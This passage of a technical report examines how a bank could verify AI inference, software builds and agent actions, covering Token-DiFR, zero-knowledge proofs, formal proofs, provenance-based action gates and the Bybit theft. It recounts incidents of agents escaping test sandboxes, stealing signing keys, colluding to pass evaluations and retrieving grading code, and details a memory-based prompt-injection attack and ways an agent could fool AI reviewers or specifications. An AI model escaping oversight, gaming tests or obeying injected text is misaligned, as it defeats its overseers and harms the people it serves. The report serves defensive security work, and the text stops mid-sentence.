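Karvonen and colleagues allow for rounding differences and measure how large they are. Their method, Token-DiFR, makes use of the way many servers choose tokens. The model gives each possible token a number called a logit, ℓ. The server adds random "Gumbel noise", g, multiplied by a temperature setting, T, and picks the token with the highest total:

> noisy logit = ℓ + T × g

The noise comes from a random-number generator that starts from a seed. A verifier with the same seed gets exactly the same noise, so any disagreement about the token must come from the logits. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model, the reference, and computes a score for each token in the supplier's text:

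> score = the reference's highest noisy logit − the claimed token's noisy logit

Here is an example with three possible tokens and a temperature of 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Noisy logit | Score if the supplier claims this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "approve" | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 0.02 |
| "check" | 1.50 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 0 |
| "reject" | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 2.22 |

The reference picks "check", so that token scores zero. If the supplier's text has "approve" instead, rounding could explain the difference because the two totals are so close, but it could hardly explain "reject".

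Now suppose the supplier secretly runs a quantized model, whose logits for the first two tokens are 2.05 and 1.48. Its noisy logits are 2.15 and 2.10, so it picks "approve". The score is 0.02, the same as for a harmless rounding difference. A single token is weak evidence, so the bank has to average the scores over many tokens and compare that average with the one for honest servers. The bank can process the whole text in one pass, which is typically several times faster than generating it.

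In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, over 98% of tokens from honest servers matched the reference exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Detecting a subtler change, in which the server stored only its intermediate results in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the largest model, the basic score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest servers used a mix of GPUs. Either matching the hardware or giving more weight to rare large gaps solved this.

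The seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test, which uses no seed, measures how probable the text is under the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting a quantized model's temperature until the average probability looked right, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model.

The bank needs the weights, so it can't use this method on a supplier's private model. It also needs the full prompt, which for a coding agent may include the supplier's confidential source code. The bank should choose the seed, because the supplier could otherwise try many seeds and release whichever output it preferred.

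Sampling at temperature zero uses no random noise, so customers can already spot-check open models without arranging a seed. But a dishonest provider could run the full model only for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and can detect 4-bit quantization from just two tokens. It has a different weakness, because a provider could write any text, run the real model over it, and submit the resulting internal values. These would show that the model had processed the text, but not that it had generated it.

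### When the model itself writes the back door

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scores to detect an attacker who controls a server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. To encode the weights, the attacker has to release some tokens that the model wouldn't have picked. A separate, isolated server replays the traffic and looks for these tokens. For a 30-billion-parameter model, this reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

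An agent that took over the supplier's runtime and edited its outputs would face the same difficulty. But Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme offers no defence if the model reveals its weights as intended behaviour. The output then matches exactly what the reference predicts.

Likewise, if the hostile bug report leads the model to write a back door, the bank can replay the prompt and every token will match, because the reference copy writes the back door too. Replay can establish which model ran, but it can't show that the answer is good, because it only checks the output against the model's own behaviour.

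### Proving inference without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider with a private model prove that it ran the model correctly, without revealing the weights. The general procedure is as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that fixes their values but doesn't disclose them.
2. It runs the model and expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations, which all hold only if every step was correct.
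3. It produces a compact proof that the equations hold.
4. The consumer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

Even an agent with full control of the provider's server couldn't produce a valid proof of a false result unless it broke the mathematics or found a flaw in the software. But the bank must learn from a trustworthy source which commitment belongs to the advertised model. Otherwise the provider could commit to a cheaper model and correctly prove that it ran that one.

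The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce a proof. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that proofs take minutes per query for large models. Karvonen and colleagues report that a 2024 system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and that a 2025 system took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. A model normally makes one pass for each token it generates, so the 2024 system would have needed over 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. A coding agent may generate thousands of tokens for one patch. Hardware attestation supports much the same claim with a small fraction of the computation, though the bank then has to trust the chip.

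Baser and colleagues offer an alternative that requires less computation and checks only part of the calculation. The provider commits to the internal values at each layer of the model, and the verifier asks the provider to open some of these values. An algorithm selects the layers that matter most to the output. With LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and verification took 0.12% as long as the inference.

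The saving comes with weaker guarantees. The verifier has only statistical assurance, because tampering in an unchecked layer might go unnoticed. The verifier must also trust whoever runs the setup to generate the system's public parameters from a secret and keep that secret hidden, since anyone who obtained it could forge the openings.

### Rebuilding the software

The bank also needs to know that the package it installs matches the source code its engineers reviewed. They can rebuild the package from that source and compare the two copies, but this works only if the build is reproducible. Many builds aren't, because tools insert the current time, the name of the build folder, or a list of files in whatever order the disk returned them. Developers can fix this by setting a fixed date, sorting the lists, and recording the exact versions of the compiler and libraries.

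If the bank relies on independent rebuilders, it might accept a package only when three out of four obtain the same digest. An attacker who had poisoned one build platform, as in the TanStack case, would then have to compromise at least two more.

But the rebuilders are only partly independent, because they use the same source, usually download the same libraries, and may all use the same compiler. If one of those libraries is malicious, all four will build the same malicious package and their digests will match.

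### A back door that isn't in the source

A compromised compiler is worse, because reading the source doesn't reveal it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*:

1. Change the compiler's source so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes.
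3. Compile this source once, install the resulting compiler, and restore the original source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the secret password to every login program it builds and passes both changes on to every new compiler. Rebuilders who use this compiler will get matching digests for an infected program.

David A. Wheeler published a test for this attack, diverse double-compiling, in 2005 and extended it in a 2009 dissertation. It tests a suspect compiler A, whose published source is S, using a second compiler T, preferably of unrelated origin. In the simplest case, compiling S with an untampered A would produce an exact copy of A.

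1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, X. Its bytes differ from A's because T generates different machine code. But if A and T are both honest, X and A behave in the same way, since they come from the same source.
2. Compile S with X to get Y.
3. Compare Y with A, byte for byte.

If A has no back door, the two files are identical. If A has Thompson's back door, the files differ because that code is in A but not in Y. T can have bugs and even other back doors, as long as it compiles S correctly and doesn't insert the same back door as A. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on GCC, a large and widely used compiler.

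An attacker would therefore have to subvert two unrelated compilers in compatible ways, which is much harder, though a capable agent with access to both projects could attempt it. A match also shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Another way to deal with an untrusted compiler is to prove properties of the machine code it produces. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a Linux process running a standard x86 program from start to finish. Because the proof is about the compiler's output, it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

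Proof-based formal verification has three parts. The specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. The proof is a series of steps showing that the program meets the specification. The proof checker is a small program that confirms each step follows from fixed rules. The consumer has to trust the checker and the specification, but not the proof's author.

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that proofs are an ideal task for language models because a proof checker rejects any step the model makes up, and the model then tries again. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review the code.

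Proofs can also be far too long for anyone to read. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write a 13-million-line proof of the theorem in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. The first human proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify.

A capable agent might look for a flaw in the checker instead of a real proof. The bank can reduce this risk by using a second checker written by different people. It must also check which axioms a proof uses, because Lean lets authors declare their own axioms and the checker accepts them without proof. An agent could declare as an axiom that its program is safe.

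### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Until recently, formal verification was impractical for most projects because it took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

Claude started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes but cover only the inputs they try. The researchers turned each test into a statement about every input up to a set size, and Claude wrote a proof that the compiled program would always exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The checker, Rocq, then verified the proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about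 180 million lines of proof. It also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the guarantee:

- It covers 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries, and not every way of using them.
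- The input must be smaller than 64 megabytes.
- The program must run in a single thread and include all the library code it needs.
- The machine code is for RISC-V processors, with a simplified model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory.

These results are strong within their limits, but the bank couldn't apply them directly to its payment software. Its servers probably use x86 or Arm processors, which need different machine code. The bank would have to trust a compiler to preserve the property, or get somebody to repeat the proof for its own machine code.

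A program can be unsafe even if it never crashes. A patch could make it send one cent of every payment to a stranger's account and still exit normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

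### Who writes the specification

A check can rule out the stolen cent only if somebody states the rule that the theft breaks. Stronger specifications are possible even for large systems. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified key security properties of the software behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the machine code. To accept the result, people have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions.

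That is 250 times less to review than the proof, but it is still a lot of highly technical text, and one mistake in it could make the proof meaningless. For comparison, seL4, a well-known verified operating system kernel, has about 8,700 lines of code.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a formal verification company, describe two ways a valid proof can fail to show what it was meant to show. First, the proof may be about the wrong program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a widely used database, it returned one essentially copied from the original paper on the method Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Proofs about the actual machine code avoid this problem as long as the description of the processor is accurate.

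The second problem is that the specification may not express what people wanted. In one test, researchers gave an AI tool the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 3ˣ. The tool translated the statement into Lean but specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

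Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements as well-formed, but only 60.5% of the translations were faithful to the original. They warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

For the patch, the bank could ask for a proof that compares the old and patched versions of the software. The specification would require the patched program to give the correct result for every input affected by the reported bug, and the same result as the old program for every other input. This is very close to the claim that the patch fixes the bug and does nothing else.

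But somebody has to define B and the correct results. If the coding agent does, it can make B slightly too large by including the input that triggers its back door, and describe the back door's behaviour as correct. The proof would then be valid even though the back door still worked. The bank should write the specification itself, or have someone the agent can't influence write it, and finalise it before the agent begins the proof.

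### Tests and AI reviewers

Few organisations have a formal specification of their software, so most rely on tests and review. Tests are good at finding accidental bugs, but a back door can be written to respond only to an input that no test includes. If the trigger is a single 64-bit payment reference, a million random tests would have about a one in 18 trillion chance of hitting it. If the agent can read the tests, it can write a patch that behaves well only on the tested inputs. Keeping the tests secret prevents this but doesn't make a random test more likely to find the trigger.

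An AI reviewer can read a whole patch and judge whether it makes sense. Anthropic's research on logic bugs compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. But in a study cited by Tolmach and Klaus, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faults in program specifications written by language models.

A reviewer that catches three-quarters of accidental faults is useful, but an agent trying to insert a back door can make repeated attempts. If it has a copy of the reviewer, it can test different versions in private and submit one that passes. If each version had a 25% chance of passing, ten independent attempts would give the agent a 94% chance of finding one. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, but the agent could also learn from each failure. It could disguise instructions to the reviewer as code comments. And if the same model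 wrote and reviewed the code, the reviewer may well miss the same faults as the writer.

The bank can put more weight on an AI reviewer's objections than on its approval. When the reviewer reports a bug, an engineer can often confirm it by running the program on the input that supposedly triggers it. When the reviewer finds no bugs, no similar test can confirm that there are none. The bank can therefore let the reviewer block a patch, but shouldn't install one on the reviewer's approval alone.

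## Authorising an agent's actions at the point of effect

If the bank finds a back door in a patch after installing it, it can remove the patch, but a payment is harder to reverse. A thief who receives money from the bank's agent can move it on within minutes, and the bank may never get it back. The bank also can't recover a file once the agent has deleted the only copy, or take back customer records emailed to a stranger. Signed logs help investigators afterwards, but to prevent the loss the bank has to check the action before it takes effect.

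The check also has to run outside the agent's process, because an agent that can run commands could edit or skip a check in its own code. An action gate is a program that receives an agent's requests and decides which ones go ahead. It works only if every request has to pass through it, the principle of complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. At the bank, the gate belongs in front of the ledger, and no other program should be able to send payment instructions to the ledger.

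### When an authorised agent works for a stranger

Most access controls establish who is making a request, but they can't detect when an AI agent is acting as a confused deputy, using its legitimate authority for someone who has none. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues trace this problem to the lack of a reliable separation between data and instructions in what an agent reads. As a result, anyone who writes text that the agent reads may end up directing it.

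Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, follow one such attack through the source code of OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Jin and colleagues used in their guardrail prototype:

1. An attacker emails a tip about a "daily health-check", which includes a web address that the attacker controls.
2. The agent summarises the email in its long-term memory and keeps the address.
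3. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email.
4. The agent finds the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address.

OpenClaw lets only the owner schedule jobs, but the owner did ask for this one. The owner can see that the agent is using the scheduling tool, but not that the address came from a stranger. OpenClaw also attaches a security warning to outside text in the model's context, but no later part of the program enforces it. When Maloyan and Namiot gave a model the warning, the note and the owner's request, its output requested the attacker's job in 19 of 20 trials. This was a small test of one unnamed model, but it is enough to rule out relying on the warning alone.

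The same thing could happen at the bank. A clerk tells the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The agent finds a forged email saying that the supplier has changed its account number, and pays the new account. The agent's identity, its credentials and the clerk's instruction are all genuine, and nobody has stolen a key.

### One payment through the gate

Maloyan and Namiot propose a gate that takes into account where the contents of a request came from. For the bank's payment, it would work as follows:

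1. The runtime labels each incoming message or file with its channel, sender and device. The bank decides which senders and devices it trusts.
2. Anything derived from labelled material inherits all the labels. This includes memory notes and the text of the agent's own requests, so the agent can't remove a label by rewording the forged email.
3. When the agent requests a payment, the runtime normalises the request. It fills in defaults, replaces abbreviations with full values and puts the result in a standard format, so that equivalent requests become identical bytes.
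4. The gate hashes the normalised request.
5. If every label is trusted, the gate can allow the payment. Otherwise it needs an attestation from the account's owner, represented here by the clerk. The attestation contains the hash, a one-time nonce, an expiry time and the clerk's identity. It arrives from a separate device over a channel that the model can't write to.
6. The gate verifies the attestation, marks the nonce as used, and only then sends the payment.

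The hash covers more than the amount and the account:

> digest = H(kind of action, list of inputs, arguments, target, owner's device)

Suppose the agent asks to pay $48,200 to the supplier's account, ending 7731, on 15 December. It has read an invoice from outside the bank, so the gate requires an attestation. The clerk approves the request at 10:00, and the approval expires at 10:10.

| What reaches the gate | Result | Reason |
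|---|---|---|
| The approved request, at 10:04 | Paid | The digest matches and the nonce is unused |
| The same request again, at 10:05 | Refused | The gate has already used the nonce |
| The approved request for the first time, at 10:12 | Refused | The attestation has expired |
| $84,200 instead of $48,200 | Refused | The digest differs |
| An account ending 9046 | Refused | The digest differs |
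| A payment date of 16 December | Refused | The digest differs |
| A request that already named the thief's account when the clerk approved it | Paid | The digest matches |

The nonce prevents an agent from sending the same payment repeatedly before the approval expires at 10:10. The expiry time is needed because an agent could otherwise hold an unused approval for months and use it after the bank had settled the invoice some other way.

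The digest includes the list of inputs, so an approval is also tied to what the agent had read. If the agent opens another email and resubmits the payment, the digest changes and the clerk has to approve it again. This is strict but useful, because the new email might have changed the agent's reasons for paying.

The last row of the table shows the confused deputy problem again. The gate prevents anyone from changing a payment after the clerk approves it, but the clerk still has to notice that the account number is wrong.

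### Seven assumptions behind the proof

Maloyan and Namiot sketch a proof that every action the gate allows either came entirely from trusted sources or had a fresh approval for those exact bytes. The proof depends on seven assumptions:

| What has to be true | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Every read or write of tracked material passes through one of ten checkpoints | An action bypasses the gate |
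| Only the software that receives a message can set its source label | A stranger's email carries the owner's label |
| The runtime can list everything that influenced the action, or else refuses it | The gate overlooks a hostile input |
| Approvals arrive only over a channel the model can't write to | The agent approves its own request |
| The runtime verifies who signed each approval | Someone forges the clerk's approval |
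| The list of used nonces survives restarts and handles simultaneous requests one at a time | One approval pays twice |
| Nobody can find two requests with the same digest | An approval for one payment fits another |

An agent's best way to defeat the gate is to bypass its checkpoints. A skill that makes system calls directly could reach the network without passing any of them, so Maloyan and Namiot require a sandbox around the whole agent. The gate's guarantee therefore depends on the agent being unable to escape the sandbox.

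The paper provides a specification and a reference program but describes no deployment. The program passes 42 tests, 13 of which only confirm that OpenClaw's source code contains the lines the argument relies on. A separate adapter connects five of the ten checkpoints to stand-ins for OpenClaw's scheduling functions. In that setup, it blocks the health-check attack and allows a harmless job. Nobody has yet tested the design against an attacker who adapts to it. OpenClaw's developers had earlier declined a less detailed proposal for similar defences.

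### What a credential lets the agent do

Few agents today need approval for each payment. More often they hold a standing credential, such as an API key, which works for any action within its limits until it expires or somebody revokes it. A separate gateway like the one in *aiAuthZ* can stop the agent from copying the key, but a confused agent can still pay the wrong account through the gateway.

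*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a narrower credential that depends on the agent's tools. The certificate contains a hash of a list of each tool's identifier, version, permissions and code hash. When the agent requests access, the verifier hashes the current list and refuses access if the two hashes differ. For example, an agent certified to write code and run tests might add a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its ordinary credentials would still work, but its capability-bound certificate would fail until a person or organisation authorised the new tool. Verification takes about 97 microseconds in the basic version.

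Checking a tool's code hash before authorising it would also force a review when a familiar tool changes. Lotfi and colleagues describe postmark-mcp, an email tool that behaved correctly for 15 releases before one added line began copying every outgoing message to an attacker. That line would change the code hash, though somebody would still have to read the new version before authorising it. For closed-source tools, Zhou's hash covers only the public description, so the tool's owner could change the code unnoticed. The verifier also needs an accurate list of current tools. If the agent's own runtime supplies that list, an agent that has taken over the runtime can submit the old one.

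| Permission | What it allows | What ends it | What happens after the forged email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing credential | Any payment within its limits | Expiry or revocation | The agent pays the thief |
| Certificate bound to declared tools | Any payment within its limits | Expiry, revocation or a change of tools | The agent pays the thief |
| Approval of a single action | One exact payment | Use or expiry | The agent pays the thief only if the clerk approves |

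Binding a credential to tools doesn't help against the forged email because the agent uses its declared payment tool in the normal way. The hostile instruction is in the agent's conversation and memory, which Zhou's hash excludes by design because they change all the time.

### Signed payment mandates

Online shops already need a form of single-action approval for agents. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is based on the observation that payment systems are designed for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*.

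AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists what the user is buying and the price.
2. The agent prepares two mandates containing the checkout's hash. The checkout mandate authorises the purchase and the payment mandate authorises the charge.
3. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the mandates to the user and obtains a signature.
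4. The company that holds the user's payment details verifies the payment mandate and releases a credential for the charge.
5. The merchant confirms that the checkout mandate matches the checkout it created, then takes payment.

If the agent swaps the goods or changes the price after the user signs, the hashes no longer match. A verifier can check the signature against the user's own credential or against a list of trusted agent providers. In the second case, the merchant trusts the provider to have obtained the user's consent.

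AP2 also has an autonomous mode for when the user is away. The user signs an open mandate that contains the agent's public key and constraints such as a maximum price. The agent then chooses a purchase and signs the final mandates, and the verifiers check that these satisfy the constraints. The constraints limit the damage, but a hostile web page can still steer the agent to a bad purchase that satisfies them.

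An agent could also try to use one open mandate for several purchases. The specification forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But this rule relies on compliance by the agent, which the protocol treats as untrusted. Whoever releases the payment credential should also record used mandates, as the provenance gate does with nonces.

AP2 was in early pilots in July 2026, according to Lumar's *AP2*, and had moved in April to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Support is also optional. Under *AP2 Mandates*, part of the UCP shopping standard that works with AP2, the mandates apply only when both the business and the platform declare support for them.

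### Bybit: valid signatures on the wrong transaction

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 shows that per-action approval can fail even when every signature is valid. Bybit (2025) reported losing more than 400,000 units of ether and a related token, worth over $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) gives a similar figure and attributes the theft to North Korea.

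Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three people to sign each transaction. They used a web application called Safe{Wallet} to prepare and review transfers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the attack from the malicious code:

1. The attackers compromised the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer and altered the web application's code.
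2. The altered code behaved normally for everyone except Bybit's signers.
3. When a signer approved a routine transfer, the code replaced it with a different transaction and sent that one to the signer's wallet for signature.
4. It then put the original details back on the page and kept the signature.
5. The attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves. It changed a stored address that determined which program controlled the wallet, and the new program let them empty it.

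The signatures were valid for the transaction that ran. A gate requiring approval of an exact hash would have accepted them, because the signers had unknowingly approved the transaction's exact bytes.

Requiring three people to sign didn't help much because they all relied on the same web application, so the attackers could get all three signatures by compromising what it displayed. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) covers the early forensic report, in which investigators found the malicious script on every computer used to start or sign the transaction.

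The signers had a second chance to notice on their hardware wallets, small devices that hold the signing keys and have their own screens, which a compromised web page can't alter. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers didn't verify the full details there. But the details were hard to interpret. One field had changed from 0 to 1, which allowed outside code to run with the wallet's authority, and most of the rest was a long string of digits. Bybit had also approved a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type in January. Rivas and colleagues suggest using a simpler wallet whose transactions people can read, and an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules before it runs.

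AP2's ban on language models in the trusted surface wouldn't have ruled out Safe{Wallet}'s page, which was ordinary web code. The approval device also has to be out of the attacker's reach and build its display from the bytes it is about to sign. Maloyan and Namiot would show the full request on the clerk's device, though they acknowledge people will make mistakes with long ones. The bank could add facts from its own records to the display. For example, a warning that the account number doesn't match the supplier's last 20 payments would expose the forged email better than any summary the agent wrote.

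### The cost of asking too often

A good display helps only if the clerk reads it. Lotfi and colleagues note that an agent may make thousands of tool calls while its operator reviews only a handful of decisions. If the bank's agent made 2,000 requests a day and the clerk spent 15 seconds on each, reviewing them would take more than eight hours. A clerk with that workload will probably start approving requests without reading them. A capable agent could encourage this by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one.

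The provenance gate could require approval very often, because it counts everything that has appeared in the model's context since the session began as an input to each action. Once the agent has opened one email from an untrusted sender, every later payment, message or scheduled job in that session needs approval. Maloyan and Namiot plan to measure the effect on ordinary tasks. Starting a new session for each task would reduce the number of approval requests, as long as the agent didn't load untrusted notes from memory.

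Fixed rules can handle routine cases without human approval. The bank might automatically allow payments under $1,000 to accounts it has paid before, and send payments to new accounts to a clerk. But 50 payments of $999 would each pass this rule and total $49,950. Lotfi and colleagues describe the same weakness in other settings, such as a 5G network managed by an agent. The agent could lower the priority of a public-safety service a little at a time, with each step passing its check, until the service missed its required recovery time. No attacker is involved, and a gate that checks each action separately can't detect the problem.

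The gate therefore needs a record of recent actions and a limit on the total. Maloyan and Namiot include a simple version for one sensitive action. By default, an agent may read the owner's contact list only ten times in 24 hours.

### Putting the rules on separate hardware

If the gate blocks an agent's action, the agent may try to change the gate's rules. The bank can make this harder by running the gate as a separate process, and harder still by putting it on a separate machine or processor.

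NVIDIA launched an Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026 that uses both approaches. NVIDIA (2026) gives as its reason a series of incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, and compares the platform to the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating web pages instead of trusting their authors. The platform has two parts:

- **OpenShell** is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests against a policy, and the operating system restricts the agent's files and processes, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*. The agent never sees real credentials, and OpenShell logs every decision to allow or deny a request, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*.
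- **Sentry** is an optional second layer on a BlueField-4, a networking processor that runs its own software separately from the main computer.

*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) explains that the BlueField-4 sits on the agent's only path to its model. Sentry inspects that traffic and can also check the main computer's memory for signs of tampering, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own reports. NVIDIA says Sentry can cut off a misbehaving agent within milliseconds. An agent that loses contact with its model can't plan another step, but a payment it has already sent may still go through. Sentry therefore needs to refuse a bad payment request before it leaves, as an action gate would.

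With separate hardware, the bank doesn't have to trust the main computer's operating system or its administrators, but it does have to trust NVIDIA's processor and software, and everyone who can edit the policy. An agent that steals a policy administrator's login could loosen the rules without attacking the processor. People who approve requests need similar protection. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to the messaging service Slack, where users can grant an agent extra permissions. An agent that can operate a user's Slack account could grant itself those permissions.

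A policy engine also can't fully check what it allows. *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (Vuksan, 2026) points out that the engine can establish that an agent may install a package, but not that the package is genuine. Vuksan's company, ReversingLabs, is an NVIDIA partner that sells package inspection, but the point also applies to payments. A rule that lets the agent pay suppliers doesn't establish whether account 9046 belongs to one.

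In October 2026 Vuksan described Sentry as still moving from a reference design to shipping products, and noted that it requires particular NVIDIA hardware. Sentry also restrains only agents on machines that have it. If the bank's agent copied a payment credential to an ordinary server, it could send requests from there that bypass Sentry. A gate at the ledger would still receive those requests and could refuse any that lacked the clerk's approval.

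## How each anchor fares against a capable agent

A gate in front of the bank's ledger will block a payment that the clerk hasn't approved, but only as long as the agent can't break into the gate or the clerk's approval device. That condition may not hold, since in 2026 AI agents escaped from test environments, stole signing keys and got a server to issue them validly signed credentials.

### What agents have done

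In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from outside. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in this proxy. They then got into Hugging Face using credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several server clusters in less than 13 hours.

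METR found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to pass their test, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93% came from those 198.

On 19 July other agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

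Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The test instructions had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, and Anthropic at first blamed the model's mistaken belief that everything was simulated. In September, Anthropic revised that explanation to say that the model had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real. In later experiments, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

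The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested two newer models on a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, never compromised it. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had been through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

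There are good reasons not to apply this result directly to a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But defenders don't always act on a warning. When OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its agents on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

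All these models also ran without the safeguards that companies add to their public products. OpenAI later found that its production software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the test infrastructure. The bank's agent is therefore much less likely to attack than the agents in these incidents. But the bank still needs its checks for when those safeguards fail and the agent attacks.

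### Taking the key

OpenAI's agents obtained signing keys from two organisations. On 12 July an agent used Hugging Face's signing material to forge an access token and download a private file. The next day, agents took the key that OpenAI's package proxy used to sign administrator credentials.

Six days later, agents running on a different model found that second key among files left from the earlier attack. They used it to sign a new administrator credential, which the proxy accepted. A stolen key works for anyone who finds it until somebody revokes it, so the supplier has to replace its keys after a break-in even if it has removed the intruder.

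Agents often found usable secrets that had been left exposed. One found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. In an AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left public, according to OpenAI's account of outside evaluations. In a third case, agents in OpenAI's test had to retrieve a "flag", a string meant to prove that they had broken in. The flags were keyed hashes, and METR reports that within hours the agents had worked out how to compute them, because the test used a default secret. This resembles PKfail, in which computer makers shipped products with a test key.

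The insertion points differ in how well they resist theft:

- **Model packaging.** Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an agent can steal the developer's login instead.
- **Generation.** A signing service on another machine, or a trusted execution environment (TEE), protects the key unless the agent breaks into the service or finds a flaw in the chip or its software. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail need somebody in the room.
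- **Output packaging.** A SLSA Level 3 platform keeps its signing key away from the code it builds.
- **Acceptance.** Rebuilding a package or checking a formal proof involves no secret, so there is nothing to steal.
- **Action.** Approval keys on the clerk's own device are hard to take. A standing credential that the agent holds is already in its hands.

### Using the signer without the key

On 26 June, before any of these thefts, an agent sent the package proxy a forged administrator credential with an invalid signature. Because of a flaw, the proxy returned a new administrator credential with a valid signature instead of rejecting the forged one. The proxy had become a signing oracle even though its key was still secret.

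The usual mathematical definition of a secure signature doesn't rule this out. It describes a game:

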